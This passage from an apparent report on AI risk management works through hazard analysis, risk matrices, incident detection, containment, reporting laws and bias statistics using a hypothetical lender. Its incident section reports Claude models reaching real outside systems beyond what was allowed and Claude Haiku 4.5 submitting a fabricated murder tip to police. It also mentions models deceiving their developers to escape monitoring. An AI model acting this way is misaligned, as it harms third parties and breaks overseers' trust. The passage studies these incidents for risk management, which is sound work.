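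It is also hard to decide what counts as a part. The practitioners whom Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed could divide up a product or a development process, but some doubted that anyone could divide up the model itself, since its functions are spread across its internal numbers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version of FMEA that covers failures in data, models, tools, human and organisational processes, attacks and governance. This would prompt the lender to examine its records and staffing as well as its software. But the analysis still considers one failure at a time, and *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* concludes that a bottom-up method can't detect complex failures of the whole system.

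### System-theoretic process analysis

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts start with a harm and work out how it could come about. Leveson developed the method from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case analysis. STPA does not score how likely a harm is.

The analysts first list the harms they want to prevent, known in this method as losses. In the lender's case, these would include creditworthy people going without loans. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to each loss, such as the lender refusing creditworthy people in one group more often than in another, and turn each hazard into a constraint that forbids it.

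Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what. At the lender, executives set a target for defaults, a credit team chooses the model's cut-off to meet it, the model scores applicants, and loan officers approve or refuse them. Downward arrows show this control, and upward arrows show feedback, mainly the default rate on loans the lender has made. The diagram would show little feedback about good applicants whom the lender refused, because it comes only from appeals.

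The analysts then ask four questions about each control action. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) lists the standard questions, and the table applies them to the credit team's power to change the cut-off.

| When is the action unsafe? | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when they should | A new version of the model gives everyone lower scores, and the team leaves the cut-off where it was |
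| Someone takes it when it causes a hazard | The team raises the cut-off while many creditworthy people in group B score just above it |
| The timing or order is wrong | The team raises the cut-off before anyone has compared refusal rates between the groups |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The team raises the cut-off for a recession and keeps it there after the recession ends |

In the second example, nothing is broken and the team is meeting its target, so an FMEA of the software might have no row for it.

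Finally, the analysts ask why someone would take the unsafe action. The credit team might raise the cut-off because its weekly report shows defaults but not refusals for each group, or because its bonus depends on defaults alone. The analysts can derive a requirement from each explanation, for example that the team must estimate the effect on each group before anyone moves the cut-off.

Several research teams have tried the method on AI. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied it to a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a system that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Some of the unsafe actions they identified were malfunctions, such as a pump releasing too little insulin. Others came from poor design, misuse, or bad coordination, as when developers receive incomplete safety requirements. They also found that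 a component's place in the diagram can change. The sepsis model only advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow its alarms, the model is in effect controlling them. The same could happen at the lender if it disciplined officers for approving applicants with low scores.

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp looked more narrowly at clinicians who use diagnostic AI. They identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them, including cases where clinicians accept a diagnosis without checking it or ignore the system altogether. They deliberately excluded poor data and faulty algorithms. A lender that did the same could find many problems with how its loan officers use a system, but it would miss any caused by its sparse records on group B.

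STPA can produce more hazards than a team can use. Hong, Timperley and Kästner applied it to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using a language model for much of the listing. They started with 20 kinds of people and organisations with a stake in the app, then derived 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Listing the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. This largely answers the complaint that hazard analysis is too slow for software companies, but people then have more to read and judge. One of the 50 hazards was that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions. For their demonstration, the researchers developed responses to three others, concerning personalisation, monitoring and consent.

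The two methods are probably best used together, but there is little direct evidence on this. Hindmarsh and colleagues found only one radiotherapy study that applied both. It identified 132 failure modes, eight of them high-risk, and 83 unsafe control actions with 472 possible causes. The AI studies show that trained people can use the methods to identify plausible hazards, but not that doing so prevents harm. As a check, Nair and colleagues went back to clinical users, who recognised several of the risks but had not encountered most of the failures in practice.

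### Ranking by expected harm and by matrix

A lender with 50 hazards and three analysts has to choose which hazards to work on first. If it can estimate the probability of each hazard and the loss it would cause, it can multiply the two and rank the hazards by expected harm. Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, in which the colour or number in each cell gives the priority. A matrix requires only rough categories, and a committee can fill one in in a morning.

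The two methods can give different results. Suppose risk A is a 40% chance that a redesigned form records incomes incorrectly, causing the lender to wrongly refuse 100 people. Risk B is a 10% chance that the next version of the model is badly trained, causing the lender to wrongly refuse 1,000.

| | Probability | Loss (wrongful refusals) | Expected loss | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product of scores |
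|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Risk B | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

B's expected loss is two and a half times A's, but A ranks first by score. The loss in B is ten times as large, but its severity score is only one and a half times as large, so the scoring removes most of the difference. If the scores were proportional to the quantities (4 and 1 for likelihood, 1 and 10 for severity), the products would be 4 and 10, and B would rank first. FMEA also multiplies scores of this kind, three of them, so its rankings can be wrong in the same way.

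Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that such errors are inherent in risk matrices. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the geometry. On a plot of probability against impact, points with the same expected loss form a curve. The cells of a matrix have straight sides, so the curve cuts across them, and some points in a higher-rated cell have a lower expected loss than some points in a lower-rated one.

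The errors are worst when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare. Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, divided at 0.5 on both scales, which rates a risk as low if both values are low and medium if only one is. Suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium, and its expected loss is 0.09. A risk with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium risk on that line has a lower expected loss than every low one, so ranking such pairs at random would be more accurate than using the matrix. Risks A and B also fit this pattern, since B is rarer and more severe.

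Cox's minimum requirement is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. For a three-by-three grid, this and two similar conditions allow only one colouring. The top right cell is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow. The bottom row holds the least likely events, so a rare catastrophe would be green. A team that looked only at the red cell would never discuss it.

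Talbot accepts the criticisms but thinks they miss the purpose of the tool, which is to give a rough order and prompt discussion. In Talbot's view, any risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. Talbot argues that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix in isolation, and that it should come with clear definitions and an estimate of costs and benefits. Talbot helped to build a risk-assessment product that includes a matrix, so isn't neutral, but the argument is reasonable for a first sort. It is weaker for the choice between A and B, where the cost estimate that Talbot recommends shows that the matrix was wrong. Talbot also suggests that adding the two scores ranks risks in the same way as multiplying them, which isn't always true. Scores of 5 and 1 rank above scores of 2 and 3 when added (6 against 5) but below them when multiplied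 (5 against 6).

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's worst case requires. The matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, and the researchers got a reversed ranking only when they added hypothetical ones. However, the low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

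They also quote a limitation from the ISO standard on risk assessment techniques that is particularly important for AI. A matrix can't add risks up, so no number of low risks counts as a medium one. If the lender rates each wrongful refusal separately, it could have 1,200 green entries for group B and no red ones, so it should rate the pattern of refusals as a single risk. Where it has even rough figures, it should rank risks by expected harm and use the matrix to present the result. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and recommends replacing matrices with ranges and probability distributions.

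### What foresight misses

Ranking can't help with a harm that nobody listed. Rao and colleagues studied this problem by comparing what developers and researchers worry about with what has gone wrong. They collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and found that only 14% had a section on risk. Most of those sections still contained the blank template. From the rest, they extracted 37,401 mentions of risk, counting repeats. They sorted these mentions into seven domains, along with the 967 risks in the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

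Developers focused on risks they can test for. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they mentioned and 27% of the incidents. System malfunctions and other limitations made up 37% of the risks mentioned and 24% of the incidents. The other five domains were as follows.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
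| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The clearest gap is malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. A developer who tests a model by itself will miss this kind of harm because it depends on how other people choose to use the model. For example, our lender could measure its refusal rates perfectly and still be unprepared for applicants who forge payslips.

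These percentages are shares of three different lists, so they don't show that developers worry too much about bias. The incidents come mostly from news reports, which tend to cover sudden and visible events. Slow harms, such as a district gradually losing access to credit, rarely make the news, and researchers may be right to give them more weight than they have in the database. A language model did the sorting, and its labels matched those of human coders about 84% of the time. That is accurate enough to trust the large difference for malicious use, but not differences of a few percentage points.

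A listed risk can be too vague to act on. One model card listed "makes mistakes" as a risk. Another, for a video generator, listed "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to a deepfake scam, a forged political speech or nothing harmful. Rao and colleagues recommend that every listed risk include at least a description of the situation in which the harm might occur.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

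Most of these methods require a probability or a score that stands for one, but a new system may have no record to base it on. A research scientist told Rismani, Shelby and colleagues that people may not know whether a harm is 10% or 90% likely: "You just have deep uncertainty about whether a future risk will transpire." On this view, a likelihood score of 4 is a guess, though it can be mistaken for a measurement.

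The objection is right about false precision, but many decisions don't need a precise figure. The lender may not know whether the probability of risk B is 10%, but to rank B above A, it only needs to know whether the probability is above 4%, because 4% of 1,000 is 40, the expected loss from A. If its analysts' estimates all fall between 5% and 20%, B ranks first. If A's probability is also uncertain, between 20% and 60%, its expected loss is between 20 and 60, while B's is between 50 and 200. These ranges barely overlap, so B should still come first unless it is much more expensive to fix.

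Where the ranges overlap a lot, the lender can collect evidence in stages. It could first run the model alongside its loan officers without acting on the scores, then use it for 1,000 applications, and expand only if the results stay within limits it set beforehand. Even a small sample can rule out a high error rate. If staff check 300 randomly chosen applications and find no misread incomes, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

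This works for frequent faults that someone can see, but not for wrongful refusals. A trial of 300 cases also provides little information about a one-in-a-million disaster or a fraudster who waits until the full launch. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMEA to an example of this kind, an advanced model that learns to deceive the people who train it. It rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as low but not zero, and treats the result as a reason to invest in better estimates and in mitigation. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies that don't depend on a probability, such as making a system stronger than it needs to be or dividing it into compartments so that damage can't spread. An organisation can also set its priorities by severity alone. Many of the radiotherapy teams in the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues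 do this for their worst failures, treating anything above a set severity score as high-risk however unlikely it seems.

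## How is harm limited, before release and after something goes wrong?

Once the lender has ranked its risks, it can avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each one, as in NIST's Manage function. Some harm will probably occur whichever it chooses, so it also needs a plan for responding when someone notices it.

### The four choices

To avoid wrongful automatic refusals, the lender could let the model only approve applications and send the rest to loan officers. Suppose the model now refuses 50,000 of the 100,000 applications it screens each year. At 20 minutes each, reading those 50,000 files would take nearly 17,000 hours, the work of about ten full-time officers. Officers could also judge applications wrongly, because they can be prejudiced or tired.

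Reducing a risk is usually cheaper, but it rarely brings the risk to zero. For example, some legal research tools look up documents in a trusted database before they answer, so that they make up less. Popchanovska and colleagues cite studies in which general-purpose models made things up in 58% to 88% of their answers to questions about US federal court cases, while research tools from two major legal publishers did so in more than 17% of queries. The questions may not have been equally hard, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, a law firm that bought one of the specialised tools would have to plan for made-up content in about one answer in six.

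Transferring a risk mostly changes who bears the financial loss. An insurer might pay the lender's legal costs, or a vendor might agree to compensate it for a faulty model, but the applicants would still go without their loans. A company also cannot transfer responsibility to its software. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument.

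Accepting a risk means deciding to do nothing more about it. That is reasonable for many small risks, such as a misread income figure that staff catch within a day. Acceptance differs from neglect only if somebody knew about the risk, had the authority to decide and wrote the decision down.

### What human review adds

The most familiar way to reduce a risk is to have a person check the system's outputs before they take effect. How much this helps depends on which outputs the person sees and how many mistakes they recognise. For example, if officers reread every refusal just below the cut-off, 30% of each group's wrongful refusals fall in that band, and the officers correct half of those, then the check corrects 15% of each group's wrongful refusals.

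| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals without review | 3,200 | 1,200 |
| Refusals that officers reread | 960 | 360 |
| Refusals that officers correct | 480 | 180 |
| Wrongful refusals that remain | 2,720 | 1,020 |
| Rate of wrongful refusal | 6.8% | 10.2% |

The review gets loans for 660 people, but it narrows the gap between the groups only from 4 percentage points to 3.4. Even that estimate is optimistic, because if the model scores people in group B too low, more of them will fall below the band that officers reread. Reviewers can also miss bias in the files they do read. For example, American doctors who could overrule a biased health score corrected only part of its bias.

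Popchanovska and colleagues describe two cases that show how weak a check can be when AI output looks finished. The technology site CNET told readers that a human editor had fact-checked its AI-written articles before publication, but it eventually corrected more than half of them. In a California court case, lawyers filed a brief containing citations that an AI tool had invented. The judge asked them to explain the errors, and their revised brief still contained false citations. The court ordered their two law firms to pay the other side $31,000.

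An editor or lawyer can't tell from fluent text which sentence is false, so the only reliable check is to look up each claim, which takes time. If the lender wants its officers to check the model's scores as carefully, it has to give them fewer files and let them approve an applicant with a low score without justifying it to a manager who prefers the model.

### What staged release adds

Using a model for a small share of applications at first, then expanding in stages, limits how many people an unknown fault can harm. If the lender used its model for all applications, it would wrongly refuse about 367 people in the first month, compared with about 18 if it used the model for 5% of them.

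A small release stage can include too few cases to reveal a fault. Among 5% of a month's applications, only about 42 would come from creditworthy people in group B. The model would refuse five of them at a 12% error rate and three or four at 8%. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the lender might miss the fault and expand the release.

Human review and staged release work better together. The 5% stage would produce about 208 refusals, and one officer could reread them all in roughly two weeks. Rereading every refusal at full scale would take too much staff time. The officer can still only estimate who would have repaid. For firmer evidence, the lender could approve a random sample of the applicants its model would have refused and see who repays. It would lose money on some of those loans, but the small first stage would limit the loss.

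Some companies start releasing a system in stages only after a public mistake. Google announced a programme of trusted testers for its chatbot Bard after a promotional video showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Shares in Google's parent company fell by as much as 9% in one day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

### Who accepts the residual risk?

With the officers' review in place, the lender expects a gap of 3.4 points, but its policy permits only two. The lender can add controls, delay the launch or change the policy. Any of these is legitimate if the person who decides is senior enough to stop the release and answers for the consequences. That rules out the model's developers and a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

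The decision should also have an end date, because otherwise a temporary exception can easily become permanent. A useful record might state that the named executive accepts an estimated gap of 3.4 points for six months, based on the reread files, and that the acceptance ends sooner if the mix of applicants changes.

Even when the executive decides carefully, other people bear the risk. A gap of 3.4 points means about 340 extra refusals a year in group B. The lender can make this less unfair by telling applicants that a model scored them and giving them a quick appeal, but they still won't have agreed to the risk.

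### Detection

After release, the first step is to notice that something has gone wrong. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers monitor their systems in layers. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower, more demanding checks examine whatever the filters flag, and providers periodically review stored logs for failures that both missed. The lender could set an alarm for any day when refusals jump, compare the groups every month and review all of the past year's decisions each January.

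Automated monitoring leaves gaps. Sidhu and colleagues illustrate their size by citing a finding that engineers or customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. In Microsoft's other cloud services, the share reported by people was 13.7%.

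The researchers offer two explanations. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from ones built for other kinds of service. A monitor can easily detect that a server has stopped responding, but it is much harder to build one that detects when a fluent answer is wrong. Users often reported those failures. The monitors also raised more false alarms for generative AI, 11.0% against 3.8% for other services.

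The study covers one company, and most of its incidents are unlike the harms that worry a lender. Of the serious incidents analysed in depth, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% invalid outputs. The 38.3% therefore does not estimate how often people are the first to notice that an AI system has hurt someone. For wrongful refusals the share is probably higher, because no monitor can detect that a refused applicant would have repaid.

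Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers may be unable to detect some incidents unless the people affected report them, especially when the effects are spread thinly. At the lender, somebody would also have to compare the complaints, since each applicant sees only their own refusal.

### Triage

Triage is the quick step after an alert in which someone decides whether the problem is real, how severe it is and who should handle it. The AI industry has no standard scale for this, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so two companies may rate the same event differently.

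Assigning an incident to the wrong team delays the response. Chen and colleagues found that many generative AI incidents at Microsoft had to move from one team to another. Engineers took an average of 1.12 units of time to bring a generative AI incident under control, about 70% longer than the 0.65 units for other services. Microsoft kept the actual durations secret.

At the lender, a clerk who receives a complaint from a creditworthy woman in group B would probably file it under customer service and rate it minor, a fair rating for a single refusal. A better triage form would prompt the clerk to consider whether the same thing could be happening to other people. A rule could also send the third similar complaint in a month to the model's owner. The severity rating should then reflect the suspected pattern before anyone has confirmed it, because lowering a rating later does little damage.

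### Containment, and what it leaves unexplained

Containment is immediate action to stop an incident from causing more harm. The lender could switch the model off, return to an earlier version, or keep the model running but have an officer read every file before refusing it. Speed matters because the gap produces about eight extra refusals in group B each week.

Suppose the lender chooses the officers, and after a month its best estimate of the gap has fallen from four points to one. Most of the extra harm has stopped, but the lender still doesn't know what caused it. The model may have learned too little from sparse records. The software that reads bank statements may mishandle cash wages, which are common in group B. The model may predict whether someone will miss a payment in the first year, even though some people in group B miss one early and still repay in full. Or the credit team may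 have set the cut-off just above the scores of many good applicants in group B.

Under each of these explanations, the gap should shrink once the model stops refusing people, so the success of the containment isn't evidence for one over another. If the lender concluded that the model was "broken", trained a new one on the same records and switched it on, the gap could return in full. The one-point gap that remains is a better clue, since it may mean that something outside the model, perhaps the bank statements that the officers also read, is putting group B at a disadvantage.

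Engineers often contain a failure without correcting its cause, which is usually the right choice under pressure. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. Engineers on call favoured faster steps, such as rolling back to an earlier version. This becomes a problem if nobody returns to the bug afterwards.

Regulators can also impose containment. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and to report within 20 days on what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but said it believed it complied with EU privacy law. It restored the service that spring after remedying several of the violations, while the authority's investigation was still open.

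### Preserving the evidence

Containment can destroy evidence an investigator will need. If the lender's engineers overwrite the faulty model with an earlier version, nobody can rerun last month's applications to see what went wrong. They should first save a copy of the faulty model, the cut-off in use, the data exactly as the model received them, each score and each officer's decision.

Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records to the technical ones, including changes made since launch, the assumptions in the risk register and who approved what. At the lender, the minutes of a meeting that raised the cut-off might explain more than the model's code. Keeping all these records reduces applicants' privacy, because the logs would contain their bank statements. The lender should restrict access to the logs and delete them on a set date, unless they are needed for an investigation.

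Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the value of old logs. After searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, the company disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in three incidents. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

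In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the company found nothing else of similar or worse severity. If Anthropic had kept its transcripts for only six months, it might never have learned of the January incident.

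### The false tip in Philadelphia

A milder incident that summer went unnoticed for more than ten weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, had a form asking the public for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled it in, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide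 Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid filling in forms.

The tip went to spam and nobody at the police department read it. No detective wasted time on it, but nobody outside Anthropic could raise the alarm either. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the tip in its own logs on 28 September. The police first heard of it on 7 October, when Anthropic notified them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had taken 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

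Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is strong containment, because a model without a connection can't submit any online form, including kinds that nobody thought to forbid. But offline tests are less like real use and may miss problems that appear only in real use.

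Suspending access doesn't show why the model invented a witness. Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, but its condition for restoring access concerns detection. Detection is a sensible place to begin because it accounted for nearly nine tenths of the delay, though the company would still be catching false tips after they had arrived.

Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. Under the definitions used for the lender, the tip looks more like a near miss than an incident, because it could have misled a murder investigation but did not. Whether anyone has to report such an event depends on whose definition applies.

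### What counts as an incident, and who must report it?

Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions. The table adds when each reporting duty begins.

| Source of the definition | What counts | Events without harm? | Deadline for reporting | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | An event in which AI leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment | No | None | No duty to report |
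| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system | Yes | None | No duty to report |
| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Not yet for high-risk systems, whose rules start in December 2027 |
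| California's SB 53 ("critical safety incident") | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Only the deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | Only the deception | 72 hours | No, from January 2027 |

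The weights in California's definition are the numbers inside a model that determine how it works. The deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. An early version of New York's law set a much higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, before legislators adopted California's wording.

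Under these definitions, the false tip belongs in the AI Incident Database as an alleged near harm. It would probably not count under the OECD's definition or as a serious incident in the EU, because nothing bad followed, and it falls far below California's threshold. Anthropic would have had no deadline under any of the three laws. A deadline might not have helped much anyway, because the EU and Californian periods run from the day a company learns of an incident. The nine days Anthropic took would have met a 15-day limit, and the 72 days before that would not have counted.

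The lender's wrongful refusals cause harm, but the California and New York laws apply to developers of the most capable models, so a US lender would have nothing to report under either. In the EU, a gap that breached discrimination law could count as a serious incident. From December 2027 the lender, as the model's provider, would generally have 15 days to report it to the authorities. The EU already separately requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

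None of these deadlines concerns the people who were harmed. A lender that reported to a regulator on the fourteenth day could comply fully and still leave 1,200 applicants believing they were bad risks.

### Redress

Redress means putting things right, as far as possible, for the people harmed. An organisation can provide redress without repairing the system, and vice versa. Air Canada said it would update its chatbot but refused to refund the customer it had misled, and he got about C$812 only because a tribunal ordered it. ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. It now searches current news when it looks for information, which should make such errors rarer, but people who read the old answer won't see a correction. The man took his case to Norway's data protection authority and demanded that it fine OpenAI.

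The lender can't tell which refused applicants would have repaid, so it should start by writing to everyone it refused while the fault was active, including people who never complained, and offer a free second review. Some will have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. Someone who took a $10,000 loan at 14% interest when the lender would have charged 9% pays about $500 more in the first year, which the lender can reimburse. It can't restore a house that the applicant lost to another buyer, which is one reason to spend more on prevention and early detection than the reimbursements alone would justify.

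### What organisations are reported to do

Popchanovska and colleagues studied how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies. They used a language model to extract the responses described in one news article per entry. The model found no responses for 2,803 entries, and a formatting fault eliminated nine more. The model then sorted the remaining 6,893 entries into types of response, with up to five labels each.

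| Reported response | Share of classified entries, depending on the database |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Investigation was the most common single label in all three databases, but the percentages leave out entries with no reported response. Across all 9,705 entries, articles mentioned an investigation in about 23%. The label is also broad enough to include investigations into an incident's impact rather than its cause. For example, after Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data, the company revoked the access token and completed an investigation into the potential impact.

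The figure for denial is almost certainly too low, as the researchers expect, because news outlets usually cover companies that publicly reject blame but not those that stay silent. Lawsuits and fines attract reporters, so their share is probably inflated, while engineers' repairs inside a company mostly go unrecorded. The same incident can also appear in more than one database.

The sorting seems good enough for broad comparisons. Two people who independently labelled 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 27% of them, so applying the categories takes a lot of judgement. But the language model agreed with each person more closely than the two people agreed with each other.

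The more serious limitation is that an article may report a promised change rather than a completed one. For example, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died sued OpenAI, and the company then said it was working to make emergency services easier to reach through ChatGPT. The study counts such an announcement as a response, whether or not the change followed. The researchers also did not measure whether any response reduced harm or prevented similar incidents. They propose linking each type of response to later recurrences, which would require following the same systems for months or years after news coverage ends.

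## What does a single wrong output show about bias?

Suppose the lender's model refuses a woman in group B who would have repaid. The lender could make three separate findings: that this refusal was wrong, that the model makes such mistakes more often in group B than in group A, and why it does so. A loan officer can support the first by reading her file. The second needs counts from both groups, because no single file contains a rate. The third needs an investigation. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) note in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* that the usual methods for detecting a bias don't reveal its source.

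A single wrong output is an error, but it doesn't show bias, which is a systematic difference between groups. A model that wrongly refused 8% of creditworthy people in both groups would make 4,000 errors a year without any gap between them. Even where the gap is real, the files don't show which refusals it caused. Of the 1,200 wrongful refusals in group B, 800 would have happened at group A's rate, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 400. If the gap only adds refusals, the chance that a model without it would have approved any given one of these 1,200 applicants is about one in three.

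### What one refusal is worth as evidence

Suppose a manager thinks that group B's rate of wrongful refusal is either 12%, which would be a disparity, or 8%, the same as group A's. The manager picks one creditworthy applicant from group B at random and finds that the model refused her. The probability of that result is 12% if the disparity exists and 8% if it doesn't. The refusal is 1.5 times as likely with a disparity as without one, so it multiplies the odds of a disparity by 1.5. If the manager had put those odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, they rise to 1.5 to 4, or 27%.

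Each approval of a creditworthy applicant slightly lowers the odds of a disparity, multiplying them by 0.88/0.92. In a random sample of 100 such applicants, 12 refusals and 88 approvals would multiply the odds by about 2.6, while 8 refusals and 92 approvals would reduce them to less than half. A manager who counted only the refusals would become more confident of a disparity whether or not one existed.

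A complaint is weaker evidence than a random pick. Group B has at least 800 wrongful refusals a year with or without a disparity, so somebody will almost certainly complain either way, and one complaint hardly changes the odds of a disparity. The number of complaints isn't much better evidence, because it depends on how likely each group is to complain. If one in 100 wrongly refused people in group A wrote to the lender and only one in 300 in group B did, the lender would receive 32 letters from group A and four from group B, and would wrongly conclude that its problem was with group A. A news story about biased lending could have the opposite effect and bring in dozens of letters from group B even if the two groups' wrongful refusal rates were equal.

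### When one case is enough

Complaints still deserve a prompt look, since checking for similar ones takes little effort. They can also lead to much larger inquiries. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose hiring software is used by virtually all Fortune 500 companies, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling lets the applicants try to prove a pattern of discrimination but doesn't establish that one exists.

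Sometimes a single case is enough to show bias, because it exposes a rule. Wang, Landers and colleagues describe how the National Football League used race-based adjustments in dementia testing, which made it harder for Black former players to qualify for concussion payments. Anyone who found that adjustment in one player's file would have known that the scoring treated Black players differently, without estimating a rate from a sample, because the same formula applied to everyone.

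Grave harm is another reason to act on one case, in order to prevent further harm. Suppose a hospital's triage model sends home a patient who then dies. If the hospital estimates a 5% chance of a systematic fault that would kill 20 people this year, the expected toll is one death, which justifies a week without the model. The hospital can suspend the model before anyone knows whether the fault affects one group more than another, but it shouldn't announce that it has found a bias.

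By contrast, approving the refused woman's loan and closing the file would leave the other wrongful refusals uncorrected.

### How many applicants a finding takes

To find out whether the gap exists, the lender needs a sample large enough to tell 12% from 8%. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the standard approximation for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with n people in each group and p̄ as the average of the two:

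n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value z₁ sets how often the test finds a gap when there is none, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value z₂ sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real gap, and is 0.842 for 80%. With p₁ at 0.08 and p₂ at 0.12, the calculation is (1.96 × 0.4243 + 0.842 × 0.4233)² ÷ 0.0016, which gives about 880 creditworthy applicants in each group.

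Group B supplies about 830 people a month, so a lender that could identify them would need just over a month at full scale to collect the sample. In the small first stage described earlier, with 5% of applications, it would need about 21 months. Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the sample needed. The lender's policy tolerates a gap of two percentage points, and telling 10% from 8% takes about 3,200 people per group. Finding "no significant difference" in 200 files is therefore very weak evidence that there is no gap.

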